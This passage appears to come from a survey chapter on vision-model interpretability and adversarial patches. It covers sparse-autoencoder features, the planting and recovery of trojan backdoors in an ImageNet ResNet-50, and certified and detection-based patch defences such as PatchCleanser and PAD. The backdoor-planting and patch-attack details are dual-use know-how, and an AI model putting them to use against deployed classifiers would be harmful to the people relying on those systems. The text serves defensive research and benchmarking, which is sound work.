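Each vᵢ is a fixed direction that represents one feature, and aᵢ is that feature's strength in this image. The vector b is a constant, and e is the reconstruction error. Training keeps e small and most of the aᵢ at zero. An image's activation vector might then be mainly a sum of the features "blue", "feather" and "branch", even though each of the original neurons responds to a mix of many things.

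Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on a layer of CLIP's image encoder. To test a feature, they changed its strength in the layer's activation x and left everything else the same, including the reconstruction error e. If x is (4, 6) and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has a strength of 5, removing the feature leaves (4, 6) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2). When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

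This shows that the network uses the feature, but not that "blue feathers" is the right name for it. The feature might respond to any blue object with a fine texture. Pasting blue feathers and then blue cloth into pictures of a nutcracker would test the name, just as the traffic light tested "coloured circles". Stevens and colleagues also note that a person still has to explore the features to find ones worth changing.

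Other work gives reasons for caution about both the names given to features and their effects. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) argue that the images that activate a feature most are a poor guide to its meaning when the classes are closely related. They instead change the feature's strength and turn the result back into a picture to see what differs. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that blurring the regions where selected features are active weakens the evidence for the class more than blurring random regions. Suppressing the features had much smaller effects and never changed the classifier's final answer, so a region's importance doesn't prove that any one feature in it is decisive.

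Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, came closer to SNAFUE's aim of finding errors automatically. In photographs that CLIP confidently misclassified, they flagged features whose attribution to the wrong class was more than three standard deviations above its usual value. They calculated attribution much as for the activation atlas. They then inspected the flagged features by hand and identified over 220 failure cases, including confusion between the two meanings of "crane" and errors caused by text in the image.

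They also tested one cue, red colouring, by changing the images. In a skin cancer classifier built on a CLIP model, a feature for this colouring counted as evidence against melanoma. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The answers therefore moved towards "not melanoma", as expected from the feature's role, whereas general damage to the images should have lowered both figures. The experiment tests a human description of a feature by editing pixels, but it changes a colour rather than adding an object.

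A language model can now do some of the inspection. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes asking a model to score, from 0 to 10, features found on chest X-rays, where 10 means clearly misleading. For a classifier meant to detect a collapsed lung, a chest drain would score high, because the drain shows that a doctor has already treated the patient.

### Searching in words with UNBOX

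All these methods need access to the network's internals. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches for cues using only the probabilities that a classifier returns. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier gives the picture a probability for the chosen class. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and tells the language model in words whether it is improving and how large the next change should be. If the average is 0.002 and the new picture scores 0.005, the program tells the language model that the description is on the right track. The program also takes single words from the best descriptions and keeps the five that score highest on their own.

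In a ResNet-50, water, waves and sea animals activated the class "snorkel", often with no snorkel present. In a vision transformer, scenes of typing activated "space bar" whether or not the key was visible. The method has trouble with cues that are hard to put into words, such as the texture of the foliage behind howler monkeys. It is also slow, taking about 15 seconds per attempt on two high-end graphics processors, so a class that needs the full 1,000 attempts takes over four hours.

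Carnemolla and colleagues tested the descriptions mainly by their similarity to class names, training captions and validation photographs. They acknowledge that similarity to the class name is an awkward measure for a tool that looks for misleading cues. For the class "snorkel", the description "water" would score lower than "diving mask" even if the classifier relied on water.

A stronger test used Waterbirds, a dataset that other researchers made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. UNBOX recovered "water" and "branch" as cues. Carnemolla and colleagues used these cues to sort the training images and retrain the classifier, which reached 88.6% accuracy on the hardest group of images, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training. Sorting by the true backgrounds gave 89.9%. The cues were accurate enough to be useful, but the bias was already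 known because the dataset's makers had planted it.

### Who has tested these cues by pasting?

Stevens, Dreyer, Carnemolla and their colleagues did not paste the objects they identified into photographs of another class, and no later study seems to have done so. The closest test may be in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024). They automatically described CLIP's neurons in words and found that many respond to several unrelated things, such as ships and cars. They then generated pictures containing things that share neurons with the wrong class, and report that these fooled CLIP at a significant rate.

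Generating a picture is a less controlled test than pasting an object into an existing photograph. An image generator prompted for waves may also add a swimmer or a mask, and any of these could raise the score for "snorkel". Pasting leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, so the experimenter can compare the model's output before and after, and can try a different object of the same size in the same place.

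Removing a cue is another controlled test. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) compares a picture with a version that lacks the cue but keeps the rest of the scene as far as possible, and counts the cue as evidence for a class if the score for that class falls. This can show that a classifier relies on water in photographs of snorkels, but not whether water would make it label a photograph of something else as a snorkel.

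Pasting each of ten wave photographs and ten grass photographs into 50 pictures of bathing caps would test this with only 1,000 insertions.

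## Can people find a planted flaw from synthesised features?

When someone looks at patches generated for bees and flies and answers "coloured circles", nobody can check the answer, because nobody knows exactly what the network learned. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by planting trojans, which are flaws trained into a model so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen wrong answer. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal a trojan unless it happens to contain the trigger, so finding one is like searching for an unknown natural flaw, except that the researchers know the right answer.

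*What Do You See?* (2020) had already used trojans to grade seven explanation methods on 36 ImageNet models. Methods that highlight the important parts of a picture can only reveal a trigger if the user has a picture containing it. When Casper and colleagues tested 16 of these methods on pictures containing patch triggers, most struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes, consistently did better. The main study therefore tested tools that synthesise the trigger from scratch.

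### Twelve trojans in one network

The team altered a small share of the ImageNet training pictures and trained a ResNet-50 on the result for two more passes. There were three kinds of trojan:

- **Patch.** The team pasted a 64 by 64 picture, such as a smiley, at a random place in 1 of every 3,000 images and changed the label to the target class. It also blurred the patch's edges, so that the network couldn't simply learn that sharp edges mean "bullfrog".
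- **Style.** An algorithm redrew 1 in 3,000 images in the colours and textures of another picture, such as jaguar fur, and the team changed the labels.
- **Natural object.** The team changed no pixels. A detector found training pictures that already contained a fork, for example, and the team relabelled them as "cicada". This affected about 1 in 1,500 images for each trojan.

| Trigger | Kind | Source class | Target class | How often the trigger works |
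|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiley | patch | any | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| clownfish | patch | any | albatross | 93.3% |
| green star | patch | wallet | orangutan | 98.0% |
| strawberry | patch | red wolf | goose | 92.0% |
| jaguar | style | any | vizsla | 98.1% |
| elephant skin | style | any | ice cream | 100% |
| jellybeans | style | piggy bank | ruler | 96.0% |
| wood grain | style | ladle | capuchin | 82.0% |
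| fork | natural object | any | cicada | 30.8% |
| apple | natural object | any | bucket | 38.7% |
| sandwich | natural object | any | cellphone | 37.2% |
| donut | natural object | any | spoonbill | 42.8% |

Four of the trojans each work on only one source class. To plant these, the team also added the trigger to pictures of other classes without changing their labels, so the network had to learn a combination of class and trigger, such as a wallet and a green star. Planting the trojans lowered the network's accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 percentage points.

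### A thousand people and eight choices

Casper and colleagues tested nine tools. For each tool and trojan, they made 100 pictures and kept the ten that scored best on the tool's own objective. They showed each tool's pictures to a group of 100 people, who chose which of eight options each set of ten resembled. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A tenth group saw the pictures from all nine tools together, for a total of 1,000 participants. No one took more than one survey.

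The table averages the results over the four trojans of each kind. One of the two feature-level methods changes a generator's internal values, as in the work with the bee and the traffic light. The other retrains the generator so it can produce many different patches.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-level patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Feature-level patch | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
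| Feature-level patch, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Feature visualisation, best version | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

On average, no single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time, but accuracy varied widely between kinds of trigger. People who saw feature-level patches identified the natural objects 80% of the time but did no better than guessing on styles. A generator trained on ImageNet may have an advantage with the objects because ImageNet's classes include similar ones, such as Granny Smith apples and cheeseburgers.

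The reliability of a trigger doesn't explain the difference. The natural objects were the least reliable triggers but the easiest to identify. Elephant skin worked every time, but with most of the tools hardly anyone recognised it.

Pixel-level patches gave inconsistent results. With them, 90% of people correctly chose the fork, but only 1% chose the apple, 3% the sandwich and 6% the donut. SNAFUE, which searches a collection of photographs, did poorly on patch triggers, partly because the collection lacked them. But even when Casper and colleagues added the four real patches to the collection, the search returned the right one among its ten results for only two of them.

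People who saw the pictures from all the tools together scored 49%, which is not significantly better than the 47% for feature-level patches alone. Picking the best tool for each trojan in advance would have given an average of 72%. For the smiley trojan, people who saw only the best feature visualisation scored 97%, but those who saw it among the other tools' pictures scored 70%.

Some pictures misled people. Only one of 100 people correctly chose the fork after seeing patches from the retrained generator, compared with 98 for the other feature-level method. If everyone had guessed at random, a score that low would occur about once in 40,000 surveys. For 12 of the 108 combinations of tool and trojan, 1% of people or fewer chose the right answer.

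### The 2024 competition

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report an open contest on the same network, held for a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Entrants had to beat the 49% record with a new method, again judged by 100 people. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks the four entries:

1. Yun and colleagues refined the retrained-generator method and set a new record. They looked for differences between the trojaned network and a clean one, and selected the strongest patches from several training runs.
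2. FEUD, by Moore and colleagues, turned an optimised patch into a realistic picture.
3. TextCAVs, by Nicolson, produced words instead of pictures.
4. Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, optimised whole pictures for the target class with few constraints on their appearance.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes FEUD's three stages. First, FEUD optimises a patch much like the toaster sticker, with extra terms that favour smoothness and contrast and discourage resemblance to the target. A CLIP model then captions the patch, and an image generator redraws it to match the caption.

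The recognition rates that Reese and colleagues give for FEUD average 45%. This is below the old record, and FEUD came second, so only the winner beat that record. FEUD scored 92% on the clownfish, which its caption named correctly. For the apple, the caption was "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", and 3% of people chose the right answer. For the jaguar style, the caption described a dog standing in grass, which is closer to the target class, a dog breed, than to the trigger. The organisers judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the competition, but when the caption is wrong, the last stage can only depict the wrong thing.

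TextCAVs uses a linear layer to convert CLIP's embedding of a word into a vector v in the network's own activation space. It then measures the network's sensitivity to that word for a given class, using the attribution formula from the activation atlas with v in place of an image's activations. It does this for the trojaned network and a clean one, and ranks words by the difference in sensitivity. For example, if "wings" scores 1.5 for the class "cicada" in the trojaned network and 1.4 in the clean one, while "fork" scores 0.9 and 0.1, then "fork" ranks higher because its difference is 0.8, compared with 0.1 for "wings". *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) later applied the method to chest X-rays as well.

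### Four secret triggers

The network also contained four natural-object trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Entrants could use any method to find the triggers and had one guess for each, with no list of options.

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
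| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE, entered by Nguyen | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot" as correct answers, so 15 of the 20 guesses were right. The triggers were weak. The chair trigger worked only 17.6% of the time, but four of the five entrants still found it.

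The wrong guesses may describe things the network really does associate with the target, since boxing gloves belong with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. The benchmark still marks them wrong because only the planted trigger counts as correct. Tagade and Rumbelow ran into the same difficulty when they simply maximised the class score, which tended to bring out the strong, ordinary features of the class and hide subtler ones such as trojans.

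### How far the test can be trusted

Networks tend to learn trojans as unusually strong associations, so a tool that finds them might still miss natural flaws. Casper and colleagues concede that real debugging may be much harder, and in the competition report they defend the test as a basic sanity check. That defence is reasonable for weeding out tools, since one that misses a strong planted flaw is unlikely to find a faint natural one, but it gives less reason to trust a tool that passes.

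People looking for a planted flaw can compare the trojaned network with a clean one, which is probably a more serious difference from a natural flaw than the strength of the association. Both entries with four correct guesses made this comparison, but nobody has a clean copy of a network whose flaws came from its ordinary training data. The other three entries, whose descriptions mention no such comparison, got 7 of 12 right. As for strength, the natural-object trojans have no higher a success rate than the baseball and the noodles, which changed the answer in about two images out of five.

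The multiple-choice format also makes the task easier. If a share k of people recognise the trigger and the rest guess evenly among eight options, the score is s = k + (1 − k)/8, which gives

k = (s − 0.125)/0.875

If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed evenly among the options, a score of 47% means that about 39% recognised it, and 30% means only 20% did. These estimates may still be too high, because people don't guess evenly. TABOR, a security tool that reconstructs triggers, had the highest average of any tool on style triggers, 27%, even though its pictures looked like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise merely resembled the right option more than the others. They used multiple choice to make the marking objective, and picked wrong options with similar colours or meanings so that the test wouldn't be too easy. The secret triggers deal with the guessing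 problem better, since nobody could choose them from a list, but the answers came from a few specialists, not from the public.

Twelve trojans are also too few to rank the tools with confidence. Feature-level patches beat pixel-level ones on eight trojans and lost on four. They led by 17 percentage points on average, but the standard error of that lead is about 12 points if we treat the 12 trojans as a sample of possible trojans. Surveying more people would hardly reduce this error, because most of the variation is between trojans. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the particular trojans and survey design, and say that no single benchmark should be used to decide which tools are useful.

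### From a picture that fools the network to a reason

In one respect, the overall score of 47% understates how useful synthesised features are for designing a patch by hand. A third of the benchmark consists of styles, which change a whole picture and give the designer no object to paste. The designer needs ordinary objects, and feature-level patches revealed those most of the time.

The misleading pictures are a more serious problem. Every tool kept the pictures that did best on its own objective, which for the patch methods was fooling the network. Pixel-level patches for the apple trojan did fool the network, but they also misled 99 people in 100. *DISTIL*, which proposes another way to reconstruct triggers, similarly criticises existing methods for not ensuring that they recover the planted trigger rather than another pattern that changes the model's answer.

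Survey participants couldn't check their answers, but a designer who sees a fork in the patches for "cicada" can test this by pasting photographs of forks into images, as with the traffic light. If pasted forks trigger the planted link as often as forks in ordinary photographs do, about 31% of the model's answers should change to "cicada".

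## PatchCleanser: a defence with a proof

Someone who discovers that forks make a network output "cicada" can retrain it on more pictures of forks, but the network may have many other weaknesses that nobody has found. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021; presented at USENIX Security 2022) describes a defence that doesn't require knowing any of them. It runs an ordinary classifier on many copies of a picture, each with a different part covered, and combines the predictions by a fixed rule.

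For some pictures, they can prove that the combined answer is right whatever the attacker does. Let x be a clean picture, y its true class and D the defended classifier. The guarantee for x is:

D(x′) = y for every x′ that differs from x only inside one square of p by p pixels

The square can be anywhere in the picture and show anything, and the attacker may know both the classifier's weights and the defence. If the proof succeeds for 62% of the test pictures, the certified accuracy is 62%, and no patch within the size limit, even one not yet invented, can reduce test accuracy below 62%.

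### Earlier proofs

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) broke two defences that had no proof, then introduced the first certified defence against patches. The method lets every pixel under the patch range from 0 to 1 and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each activation could take. A picture is safe if the true class still wins in the worst case for every position of the patch. This was too slow for ImageNet. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) instead classified narrow vertical strips of the picture separately and counted their votes. A patch m pixels wide touches only m + s − 1 strips of width s, and at worst each of those switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up. A 32-pixel patch touches 51 strips of width 20, so a lead of more than 102 votes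 is safe. This method certified 13.9% of ImageNet pictures against patches covering about 2% of the picture. PatchGuard (Xiang and colleagues) certified 26.0%. It used networks in which each cell of the last feature map depends on only a small region of the picture, so that a patch can affect few cells, and then removed the cells with suspiciously strong evidence. Strips and small regions both limit how much of a picture the classifier uses at once, and neither method classified more than about 55% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly.

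### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser lets the classifier see nearly the whole picture. It uses a set of masks, squares that blank out part of the picture, arranged so that at least one of them completely hides the patch wherever it is. The procedure is:

1. Cover the picture with each mask in turn and record the classifier's answers.
2. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, find the most common answer. Take each mask that gave a different one, leave it in place, and add every mask in the set as a second mask.
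4. If all the two-mask answers for one of these masks agree, return that answer.
5. If no mask passes this test, return the most common answer from the first round.

Suppose a small baseball in a photo of a grey whale makes a classifier label the whale as a great white shark. In the first round, the classifier still outputs "great white shark" for 34 of the 36 masks, because they leave enough of the ball visible. One mask hides the ball, and the output is "grey whale". The other hides the whale's head but not the ball, and the output is "submarine".

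In the second round, the mask over the ball passes because the prediction stays "grey whale" with every second mask. The mask over the head fails because the prediction changes from "submarine" to "grey whale" when a second mask hides the ball. The defence therefore returns "grey whale".

### Why the final answer must be right

The proof requires only that the classifier label the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks. A pair may be the same mask twice, so the classifier must also be right under each mask alone.

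An attacker now adds a patch. Let M be a mask that hides it. With M in place, the patched picture and the clean one are identical, pixel for pixel. The defence could return a wrong answer in only three ways:

- **All the first-round answers agree on a wrong class.** This can't happen, because the answer under M is right.
- **A mask with a wrong answer passes the second round.** One of the second masks is M. With M added, the patch is hidden and the answer is right, so the two-mask answers do not all agree on the wrong class and the mask fails.
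- **No mask passes, and the most common answer is wrong.** In that case M disagreed with the most common answer, so the defence tested it in the second round. Every pair that includes M hides the patch, so all of its two-mask answers are right and M passes, which contradicts the assumption.

The defence always returns some answer, so it must return the right one. The proof makes no assumption about what the patch shows or how the classifier reacts to it, so it holds however cleverly the patch is designed.

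A picture can fail the condition without being vulnerable, because the classifier may be wrong under one pair of masks even though no patch could exploit the error. Certified accuracy is therefore only a lower bound. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Xiang and colleagues certified 63.6%, while the stronger of two attacks they tried reduced accuracy to 69.9%. Accuracy against the worst possible patches lies between these figures.

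### From 37,249 masks to 36

A mask the same size as the patch would need a copy at every possible position. For a 32 by 32 patch in a 224 by 224 picture, that is 193 × 193 = 37,249 masks and about 694 million pairs. Larger masks make the number manageable. For a picture n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each side, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m are:

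s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

With n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, s is 33 and m is 64. A 64-pixel mask that starts at pixel 0 hides any 32-pixel patch that starts between pixels 0 and 32. The next mask starts at pixel 33 and hides patches that start between 33 and 65, so there is no gap. Six positions in each direction give 36 masks.

Checking the condition for one picture takes 36 predictions with single masks and 36 × 35/2 = 630 with two different masks, or 666 in total. Classifying a picture usually takes far fewer, because the second round runs only if the first-round predictions disagree. A vision transformer took 16.7 milliseconds per picture without the defence and 672.4 with it, about 40 times as long, so on average the defence needed little computation beyond the first 36 predictions.

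Using only four masks cut the time to 78.8 milliseconds. But each mask then had to be 128 by 128 pixels, a third of the picture, and certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%.

### ImageNet results from 2021

With PatchCleanser set to defend against patches covering 2% of the image, the vision transformer classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% without the defence. Its certified accuracy was more than twice PatchGuard's.

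| Largest patch | Share of picture | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 2% | 62.1% |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2% | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 25% | 20.5% |

Much of the gain came from being able to use a strong classifier without changing its design. Assuming too large a patch lowers accuracy on clean pictures only slightly, and it stayed above 80% even for the 112 by 112 size. However, the proof then works for fewer pictures.

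### One round instead of two

*CertMask* aims to get the same guarantee from a single round of masking. It arranges the masks so that k of them completely hide the patch, wherever it is. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns a class that appears exactly k times or, if there is none, the most common answer. With k = 6, it reports 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a 2% patch.

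The saving in predictions is doubtful. The number of pairs does grow with the square of the number of masks, but CertMask's masks are smaller, so it needs more of them. By its own formula, 48 by 48 masks and a 32 by 32 patch require

(3 × 224/16) × (2 × 224/16) = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks

This is more than PatchCleanser's maximum of 666 predictions. Xiang and colleagues had already described a variant of their second round that adds at most one prediction per mask, with the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy.

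A more serious problem is that the theorems in CertMask prove only that the masks cover every position k times, not that the rule for combining the answers then picks the right class. That rule can fail. Suppose that six masks hide the baseball completely and a seventh leaves a strip a few pixels wide uncovered. The classifier labels all seven of these masked images "grey whale" and the other 1,169 "great white shark". No class appears exactly six times, so the rule returns the most common one, the shark. PatchCleanser's second round rules out this kind of failure.

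The 75.5% is therefore not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. It is closer to the 74.3% certified accuracy that Xiang and colleagues measured for Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence. The guarantee in Minority Reports is weaker than PatchCleanser's because it covers only the detection of an attack.

### Hidden digits on traffic signs

PatchCleanser works with any classifier, but the proof succeeds only if the classifier can still recognise the picture under two masks. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found that this condition almost never held for German traffic signs when the classifier had ordinary training. They could certify only 1.7% of the test pictures on a five-layer network and 4.8% on a ResNet-50.

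Traffic signs often differ only in a small symbol in the middle. When a mask covers the digits, speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same. For the small network, a single mask at the border caused errors on about 3% of pictures, but each of the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. A picture is certified only if all 666 answers are correct, and none of the 651 speed limit pictures was certified.

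The masks can also hide much more of the picture than the patch can. In a 32 by 32 picture, the assumed patch covers 25 pixels, while two 9 by 9 masks can hide 162, or 16% of the total. A classifier may therefore fail the condition even when the patch would leave most of the symbol visible.

Saxena and colleagues changed only the training. They covered every training picture with two masks from the defence's set, and half the time they picked one of them from the 16 masks nearest the centre. This forces the network to use whatever part of the symbol is still visible. The proof still applies because the defence and the check stay the same.

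| Network and training | Clean accuracy with defence | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, no defence | Accuracy under attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, with masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, with masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

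With ordinary training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy under attack because the masks caused errors. The attack figures come from digital patches optimised against the undefended networks, so a patch designed for the defence might do more damage. The certified figures don't have this weakness, but they come from 2,000 test pictures and one training run for each network.

The comparison understates how well the original PatchCleanser works. Xiang and colleagues normally train their classifiers with two large squares blanked out at random in each picture, but Saxena and colleagues trained their ordinary networks without any masks. The original study had found the same failure on photographs of house numbers, where a ResNet's certified accuracy was 0.9% without this training and 65.3% with it. Random squares might have helped on traffic signs too, so the table doesn't show how much of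 the gain is due to using the defence's own masks.

### Pictures that may already contain a patch

The check needs a clean picture and its true label, which are available for a test set but not for a new picture from a camera. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *MRCert* that if the classifier's answer for the unmasked picture is used in place of the label, the check can't certify a successfully attacked version of a picture that passed when clean. The mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, which differs from the answer for the unmasked attacked picture, so the check fails.

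MRCert uses up to four masks at once. If the answer stays the same under every pair of masks, it returns that answer. Otherwise, it searches for one mask such that adding any two more doesn't change the answer. It certifies such a picture if adding any three more doesn't change the answer either.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 32 by 32 patches. When a patch fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the right answer with a certificate 24.8% of the time. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, never did. However, MRCert's stricter condition lowered its certified accuracy on clean pictures to 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE.

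A certificate of this kind means only that the patch has not changed the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because the method may misclassify the clean picture.

### Baseballs, labels and repeated words

The proof covers any patch that fits inside the assumed square, whether it is a pasted baseball or a calculated pattern. However, natural patches are often large. Those SNAFUE found covered 15% of the picture, and the toaster sticker needed to cover about 10% to work reliably. Both sizes fall between the last two rows of the ImageNet table, so certified accuracy against them would be between 20.5% and 46.1%.

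The figure may be lower still for similar classes, where ordinary objects work best. Certified accuracy ranged from 100% for hamsters to 4% for some classes, including the Appenzeller, a dog breed that resembles several others in ImageNet. When two classes are that similar, hiding one distinguishing feature can change the model's answer, which makes the picture fail the check.

The guarantee also covers a single label reading "iPod" if the label fits inside the assumed patch, and the classifier can be CLIP with a fixed set of captions. Shape matters as well as area, because a label 40 pixels wide and 12 high doesn't fit inside a 32 by 32 square, even though it has fewer than half the pixels. Xiang and colleagues showed that masks for six rectangular shapes can handle every rectangle covering up to 1% of the picture. Handling all these rectangles lowered certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet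 pictures from 68.2% for squares to 49.8%.

The single-patch guarantee does not cover the attack that writes a word in eight places, because no single mask hides all eight copies. The separate black and white stickers on the stop sign are outside the guarantee for the same reason. In principle, the defence can handle several patches by using several masks at once, but the classifier must then be right under twice as many masks as there are patches. Eight words would require 16 masks. At 64 by 64 each, arranged in a four by four grid, these would hide 96% of the picture, so no classifier could pass. Even with only two patches, of 1% each, certified accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%.

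*Filtered-ViT* (2025) makes a similar criticism of Levine and Feizi's method, noting that flaws in medical images can be irregular and spread over several regions. If a patch is larger than the defender assumed, the proof no longer applies, though the defence may still return the right answer.

### When the pasted object is a reasonable answer

If someone pastes a baseball into a certified picture of a grey whale, PatchCleanser will still output "grey whale". This is because, under the guarantee, only the original picture's label counts as correct, even though the altered picture does contain a baseball.

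This can be wrong for an ordinary photograph of a small object. Suppose a photograph shows a real baseball on a beach, and the correct label is "baseball". One mask hides the ball, and the answer changes to "sandbar". Adding a second mask doesn't change that answer, so the defence treats the ball as it would an attacker's patch and returns "sandbar".

No other defence could avoid this conflict entirely. Suppose two clean pictures differ only inside a patch-sized square, and one is labelled "sandbar" and the other "baseball". An attacker can turn the first into the second by pasting in the ball. A defence with a guarantee for the first picture must still answer "sandbar" after this change, but that answer is wrong for the second picture, so at most one of the two can have a guarantee.

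Allowing several labels per picture removes part of the problem. In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and apply PatchCleanser to each. They measured average precision, which is high when a system finds the objects in a picture without reporting others. On a collection of everyday scenes with 80 classes, an undefended model scored 91.1% and the defended one 85.3%. The guaranteed score against any patch covering 2% of the picture was 44.9%.

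Part of that guarantee comes from a patch being in only one place. If a patch has to be in the bottom left corner to hide the dog and near the top to hide the people, it can't hide both. Taking this into account raised the guaranteed score from 41.8% to 44.9%.

If each label gets its own yes-or-no question, "whale" and "baseball" can both be right. But the procedure still tends to answer "no" for the baseball, because one mask hides it and adding a second doesn't reveal it. If the original picture had no baseball, "yes" counts as an error under the guarantee.

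Jacob and colleagues also calculate certified recall, the minimum share of the original objects that the system is guaranteed to still report. This is fairer when the pasted object is real, because it penalises losing the whale but not adding the baseball. But it is too lenient for the toaster sticker, because it also ignores a false report of a toaster.

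## Defences that find and remove the patch

PatchCleanser covers every part of a picture in turn because it doesn't try to locate the patch. A defence that can locate the patch needs to cover only that area, and it doesn't have to assume the size or number of patches. But such a defence has no proof of robustness. If it misses the patch, the model receives the attacked picture unchanged, so the defence depends on the signal it uses to find the patch.

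### Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels

Pixel-level patches are usually dense textures in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, used this as the signal. (The "gradients" in the title are differences between neighbouring pixels, not slopes of a class score.) Their method measures the difference at every pixel and scales the results so that the largest in the picture is 1. It then divides the picture into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and selects those with an average above 0.1. In these blocks, each pixel value x becomes

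x × (1 − λg)

where g is the scaled difference at that pixel and λ is usually 2.3. A pixel with a g of 0.2 keeps 54% of its value, and one with a g above 0.43 turns black.

On ImageNet photographs, patches covering 2% of the picture cut Inception v3's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and the defence raised it back to 70.9%. It also restored the right answer for 90.5% of 1,000 pictures that a patch had made the model classify as toasters. The defence lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 71.1%, presumably because fur, grass and lettering also contain sharp changes.

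### A network trained to mark patches

*Segment and Complete* (SAC, 2021) trains a network to mark every pixel that belongs to a patch. The marks can be ragged, so a second step completes their shape. This step is guaranteed to remove the whole patch if the marks differ from the patch's true outline by no more than a set number of pixels.

That condition depends on the trained network, which may not recognise kinds of patch it has never seen. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, counted how often SAC covered at least half of a patch. It did so for all of the noise-like patches, about a third of a set of printable patterns, and fewer than 2% of the patches for five of six natural-looking designs.

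### PAD, step by step

Jing and colleagues wanted signals that don't depend on what a patch looks like. They reasoned that a patch has little to do with its surroundings, and that it often comes from a different source and so has a different image quality. Their defence, PAD, works as follows:

1. Slide a small window over the picture and compute the mutual information between each window and its neighbours above, below, left and right. Average the results to make a map.
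2. Save the picture again as a JPEG at several quality levels, and map how much each pixel changes.
3. Scale both maps to the same range, average them, set the lowest 80% of values to zero and remove isolated specks.
4. Use SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model, to outline every region in the picture. Blacken each region that lies more than half inside the highlighted area.
5. Run the object detector on the result.

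Mutual information measures how much one window reveals about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a, b) is the share of positions at which the first window has the value a and the second has b. If both windows are half black and half white, the mutual information, using logarithms to base 2, is 1 bit when their colours match at every position and 0 when the colours are unrelated.

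Step 2 works because JPEG files store rounded numbers, with coarser rounding at lower quality. Suppose the original picture was saved with values rounded to multiples of 10, so 63 was stored as 60. Saving it again with the same rounding changes nothing. But a patch from a file rounded to multiples of 7 can contain the value 63, which becomes 60 when saved with rounding to multiples of 10. Saving the picture again therefore changes the patch but not its surroundings.

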